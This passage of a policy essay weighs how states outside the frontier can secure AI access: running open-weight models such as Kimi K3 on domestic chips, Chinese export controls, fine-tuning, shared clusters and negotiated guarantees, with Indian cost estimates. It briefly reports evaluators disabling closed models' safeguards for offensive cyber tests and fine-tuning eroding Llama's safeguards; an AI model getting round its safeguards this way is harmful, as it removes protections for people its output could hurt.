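Before the department lifted the controls, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also promised US officials expanded early access to future models for testing. Foreign governments seem to have had no say in these terms. At that month's G7 summit, the US offered its allies nothing on the ban, according to *The Models Trying to Replace Fable* (2026), from the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. The US also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, the German broadcaster DW reported,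 so switching to another American supplier might not have helped.

Losing Fable did less practical harm than feared because Anthropic's other models stayed available. A bank in Mumbai that lost Fable could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, which is far more capable than Sarvam-105B. A national model would have been useful only if the US had cut off many more models or kept the restriction for much longer. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that they are generalising from one case, but argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works.

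### The argument for running models instead of training them

In August 2026 Woodward and Rogoyski argued that most states can afford to control inference but not to train frontier models. Staying at the frontier costs billions of dollars, and more each year, while any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. Much of network defence, such as sorting through logs or deciding which software to patch first, doesn't need the best model. A foreign government also can't switch off a model that runs on a country's own machines.

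Woodward and Rogoyski give rough costs for what they think a state without a frontier developer should buy:

| Capability | Indicative cost |
|---|---|
| Domestic chips that run models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Fine-tuned model for national languages or services | Less than $10 million each |
| Staff who can test, adapt and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

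They don't claim that this matches the frontier, so they also want governments to negotiate for access to the best foreign models.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also argues that countries behind the frontier may gain more from adopting AI quickly than from controlling it. For example, a ministry that waits three years for a national model could have been using an existing one during that time.

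### Running open-weight models on domestic chips

The best open-weight models are large. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 connected accelerators. Renting 64 B200s through the IndiaAI portal, at ₹323 an hour each, costs about ₹18 crore ($1.9 million) a year. They would serve roughly 160,000 people at OpenAI's 2025 ratio of users to chips.

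SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the French developer Mistral borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia GB300s. That is about $60,000 per GPU if the loan covers the whole cost. At that price, $100 million buys enough chips to run 26 copies of Kimi K3, which might serve 4 million people. Woodward and Rogoyski's budget is therefore realistic for serving officials, hospitals and power companies, but not for offering a free chatbot to everyone in a country the size of India.

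Companies can already rent this kind of service, such as Sarvam's Token Factory, and open-weight models are often cheap to use. Gordon (2026), an editor at Fortune, compared the price of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, $3.48 per million output tokens, with that of Fable 5, $50. DeepSeek said its model was three to six months behind the frontier.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3 on 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs code in web browsers. Kimi never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any code, while the best closed models managed it on about 20 of the 41. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi succeeded in one of ten attempts and the strongest closed models in six or seven. The evaluators had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers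 would get less help from them than these scores suggest. A defender trying to find holes before an attacker does would still prefer the closed models.

Running a model at home keeps sensitive data in the country and protects against sudden loss of access, but the chips still come from American designers. Users can lose access even to an open-weight model if someone else hosts it. In July 2026, Washington was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, and companies including Microsoft and Nvidia publicly defended open weights. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies. At two bytes per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 5.6 terabytes and fits on one large hard drive, which costs very little compared with the chips.

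### Whether Chinese developers will keep releasing weights

A stored model keeps working, but it gradually falls behind newer ones. Countries that rely on open weights therefore need new releases, and many of the strongest have come from China.

In July 2026 Chinese officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai discussed limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Later that month President Xi Jinping publicly called for openness in AI, but also for security and control. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concluded that the government hadn't yet decided how to balance these aims.

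On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says that companies had to start registering some transfers that day, before the rules were final. The draft would simplify licensing for open-source exports and exclude technology that is already public, so it wouldn't affect weights that people have already downloaded.

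*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that an account linked to China's state broadcaster later described the thresholds. They cover models that were trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, have more than 2 trillion parameters, or rank among the ten most capable in the world. Kimi K3 is above the parameter threshold, so a successor of similar size would probably need permission. The models most useful to other countries are the most likely to meet at least one of these thresholds.

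The draft covers exports of model weights, which nobody can take back, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, which a developer can switch off at any time. If China tightened the rules, foreigners might therefore still be able to rent its best models, but they would lose the access to weights that protects them against a cut-off.

So far the releases have continued. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the new registration and received permission for open-source release and overseas licensing, according to the same account. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights were available to download that month. The Straits Times opinion column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as Beijing making clear that it could stop the releases if it wanted to.

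A government can reduce this risk by also testing open-weight models from other countries. Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss are both American, as is a model that the startup Thinking Machines released in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Relying only on American models would bring back the dependence on Washington, so it makes sense to keep models from both countries.

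### Fine-tuning for local languages and services

Fine-tuning adapts an open-weight model to a country's needs at a small fraction of the cost of training one from scratch. Take a model with 31 billion active parameters and train it further on 50 billion tokens of Indian-language text:

$$6 \times 31 \times 10^{9} \times 50 \times 10^{9} \approx 9.3 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}$$

At 35% utilisation, this takes about 7,500 H100-hours and costs ₹11 lakh ($12,000) at the full portal price. Even with dozens of trial runs, the computing would cost less than $1 million. Most of a budget of several million dollars would therefore go on collecting data and paying engineers and native speakers to check the results.

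Most national models whose starting point is publicly known are fine-tuned versions of foreign open-weight models, according to CNAS. Three-fifths of those foreign models are American, and Meta's Llama is the most common. Almost no projects used Chinese models before 2025, but projects in six countries now do. Projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE started from Alibaba's Qwen.

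The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the fine-tuned model translated them better than Meta's Llama Scout. Ticino didn't need a frontier model's abilities for this work, and it could keep the documents on machines it trusted.

Fine-tuning has two main weaknesses. It can damage a model's safeguards, as it did with the Thai and Nordic versions of Llama. It also ties the project to one foreign model. To switch to a better one, the team has to repeat much of the training, although it can reuse its data and tests. Unless the team can do its own pre-training, the national model stops improving if no better foreign model comes out.

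### Sharing chips and staff among countries

Countries can also share a machine that none of them would buy alone. The EU's supercomputers already work this way. The Latvian company Tilde, for example, trained its model on one in Finland. The planned gigafactories would do the same on a larger scale.

As a rough illustration, suppose ten countries shared the cost of training a model with as much compute as Grok 4. The final run would cost about $590 million at India's six-month price. If final runs are 10–23% of research compute, as at the three companies Epoch AI studied, the whole project would cost $2.6–5.9 billion, or $260–590 million per country. India has allocated about $480 million to compute over five years. Ten committed governments could therefore afford to match the largest training run known as of July 2025, though the frontier has since advanced.

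Countries that wanted to train a frontier model together would have to build one large cluster. Isambard-AI, Alps and ABCI 3.0 have about 22,000 GPUs between them, but they are in three different countries. Teams could therefore use them for separate experiments and share the results, but not for a single training run.

*Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) proposes that countries other than the US and China coordinate and specialise in different parts of AI. This avoids duplicate spending, but each country then depends on its partners. A government that gave up its own training team would need to trust the others to share the model.

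India's deal with the UAE is a smaller example. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes a planned 8-exaFLOPS supercomputer in India. The Emirati company G42 will build it with the American chip company Cerebras and an Abu Dhabi university. At 16-bit precision, it would be as fast as about 8,100 H100s, twice the speed of Sarvam's cluster. The UAE will pay for it, and Indian rules will apply, including a requirement to store data in India.

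Joshi treats this as a promising middle course, but also cites reports that G42 plans to build, own and operate such facilities for several governments, starting with India. If G42 owns and operates the machine, India's control depends mainly on its laws and the contract. India can require the data to stay in the country, but it may not be able to make an unwilling foreign operator keep the machine running well or replace outdated chips.

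Every joint project also has to decide who uses the machine first. The host country can seize it in an emergency, and a large member can demand more time than it paid for. Agreements should therefore give each member a fixed number of hours a year and let any member that leaves take its data and models with it.

### Negotiating guaranteed access

Of the alternatives, only guaranteed access to foreign models would let a country use frontier models. The guarantee has to come from the US government. A contract with the developer isn't enough, because Anthropic would have had to obey the June order whatever it had promised its customers.

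Woodward and Rogoyski suggest asking for published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exceptions for allies and a remedy if access stops. They also want developers to keep serving allies' cybersecurity agencies and critical infrastructure even when other users lose access. This is more realistic than asking for access for everyone, since the US exempted trusted partners within two weeks in June. But the organisations that regained access to Mythos on 26 June were all American.

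Current American offers don't go this far. The American AI Exports Program promises partners "sovereign" AI, but advanced chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure remain American or under American control, according to CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026).

Access requires political concessions. Joshi reports that the UAE has spent about $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024. It gained bargaining power in Washington by hosting American supercomputers and investing in American companies. But it had to reduce its ties with China in return, and Joshi concludes that it replaced much of its reliance on Beijing with reliance on Washington.

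Even a signed promise may not hold in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The US stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. The US has reasons to be reliable, since its AI companies want foreign revenue, but those reasons did not prevent the June ban. CEPA, another Washington think tank, says the ban pushed European and Asian customers to look for less erratic suppliers.

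### The strongest case for training at home

The most persuasive reason to train models at home is to build skills. Engineers who have only fine-tuned other people's models may not know how to prepare trillions of tokens of data or rescue a failing run on thousands of chips. If foreign developers stopped releasing weights, a country without engineers who can do this work would need years to replace those models. CNAS finds that about 40% of national model projects now train from scratch, a new high, partly because governments fear being cut off. All of the models trained this way are far behind the frontier.

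Woodward and Rogoyski agree that talent is essential, but the national models in their list of affordable options are all fine-tuned. The list omits the modest models that many countries already train from scratch. Pre-training Sarvam-105B took about $0.9–1.5 million of compute. Experiments at the usual ratio would bring the total to about $4–15 million, which overlaps with Woodward and Rogoyski's budget for a single fine-tuned model, though salaries and data would add to the cost. A country can therefore keep a working pre-training team without trying to reach the frontier.

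Woodward and Rogoyski are right that most states can't train frontier models. But India or South Korea could afford research compute on MiniMax's scale and, with enough experienced people, aim for models just behind the frontier.

The argument that a national model gives a country bargaining power is weaker. Having its own model lets a country refuse bad terms in principle, but OpenAI has little reason to fear losing Indian customers to Sarvam-105B, which is much less capable. Joshi attributes the UAE's influence to its money and data centres, although it also had its own Falcon models. For now, Chinese open-weight models put more pressure on American suppliers than any national model does, and every country benefits from that without paying for it.

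Neglected languages are a good reason to spend public money, but not necessarily on pre-training. According to Business Standard, Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan told a conference that 57% of people prefer to use AI in their own language, and that models for India have to work in Indian languages from the start, mainly through speech. Yet Google's Gemma models scored higher than Sarvam-105B on knowledge of India in tests by NVIDIA and AI4Bharat. For major languages such as Hindi, a foreign model with good local fine-tuning may be the better product.

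Foreign companies have much less reason to serve Santali speakers, but a new model would be limited by the same shortage of Santali text and recordings as an existing one. Paying for that data, as Sahdev proposes, would help whichever model India used, and publishing it might improve foreign models too. Raghavan also objects that Indians' questions leave the country and help train foreign models. Running an open-weight model in India solves that problem without any pre-training.

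Joshi concludes from India and the UAE that no middle-sized power can be fully independent in AI. She recommends building strength in a few areas, working with several partners and staying flexible as technology and politics change. The advice is sensible, but two countries are a small sample, and the supercomputer at the centre of her argument was still only an agreement when she wrote. India has 1.4 billion people and the UAE is very wealthy, so a smaller or poorer country may not get the same terms.

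### What a subsidy should buy

These choices call for different kinds of compute:

| Aim | What to buy | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Run open-weight models | Inference chips with plenty of memory, at several domestic sites | Permanent capacity that can serve live users |
| Fine-tune models | A few thousand GPU-hours per project, plus data and reviewers | Leases of several weeks, with guaranteed renewal |
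| Share a cluster | A stake in one large machine | Fixed hours each year and a right to leave |
| Negotiate access | Credits for foreign models, and staff to test them | Notice before withdrawal, and a domestic fallback |
| Train from scratch | Thousands of GPUs on one network | Leases of six months or more, with a follow-on award |

Existing schemes would need new rules to support a live public service. Britain's Rapid Access route excludes products already on the market. A portal with seven-day leases can't support one either, because an inference service can't shut down every week while its operator looks for another machine.

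A fallback also needs chips that are available immediately. Running ten copies of Kimi K3 would take 640 B200s and cost about ₹181 crore a year at the portal price, which is 4% of the IndiaAI Mission's five-year compute allocation. The government could lend those chips to researchers and reclaim them in an emergency, as Britain can already do by pausing projects on its public machines. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend regularly practising the switch from a foreign model to the domestic one, because software built around one model may fail with another.

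India will soon have to choose how to arrange its GPUs. If it buys five years of time on 10,000 of them, it could spread them across many providers, which would suit inference and fine-tuning. It could also pay more for one connected cluster and switch it between training and inference as its needs changed. Scattered GPUs would be very hard to turn into a training cluster later, so India has to decide in the tender, before anyone installs the chips.
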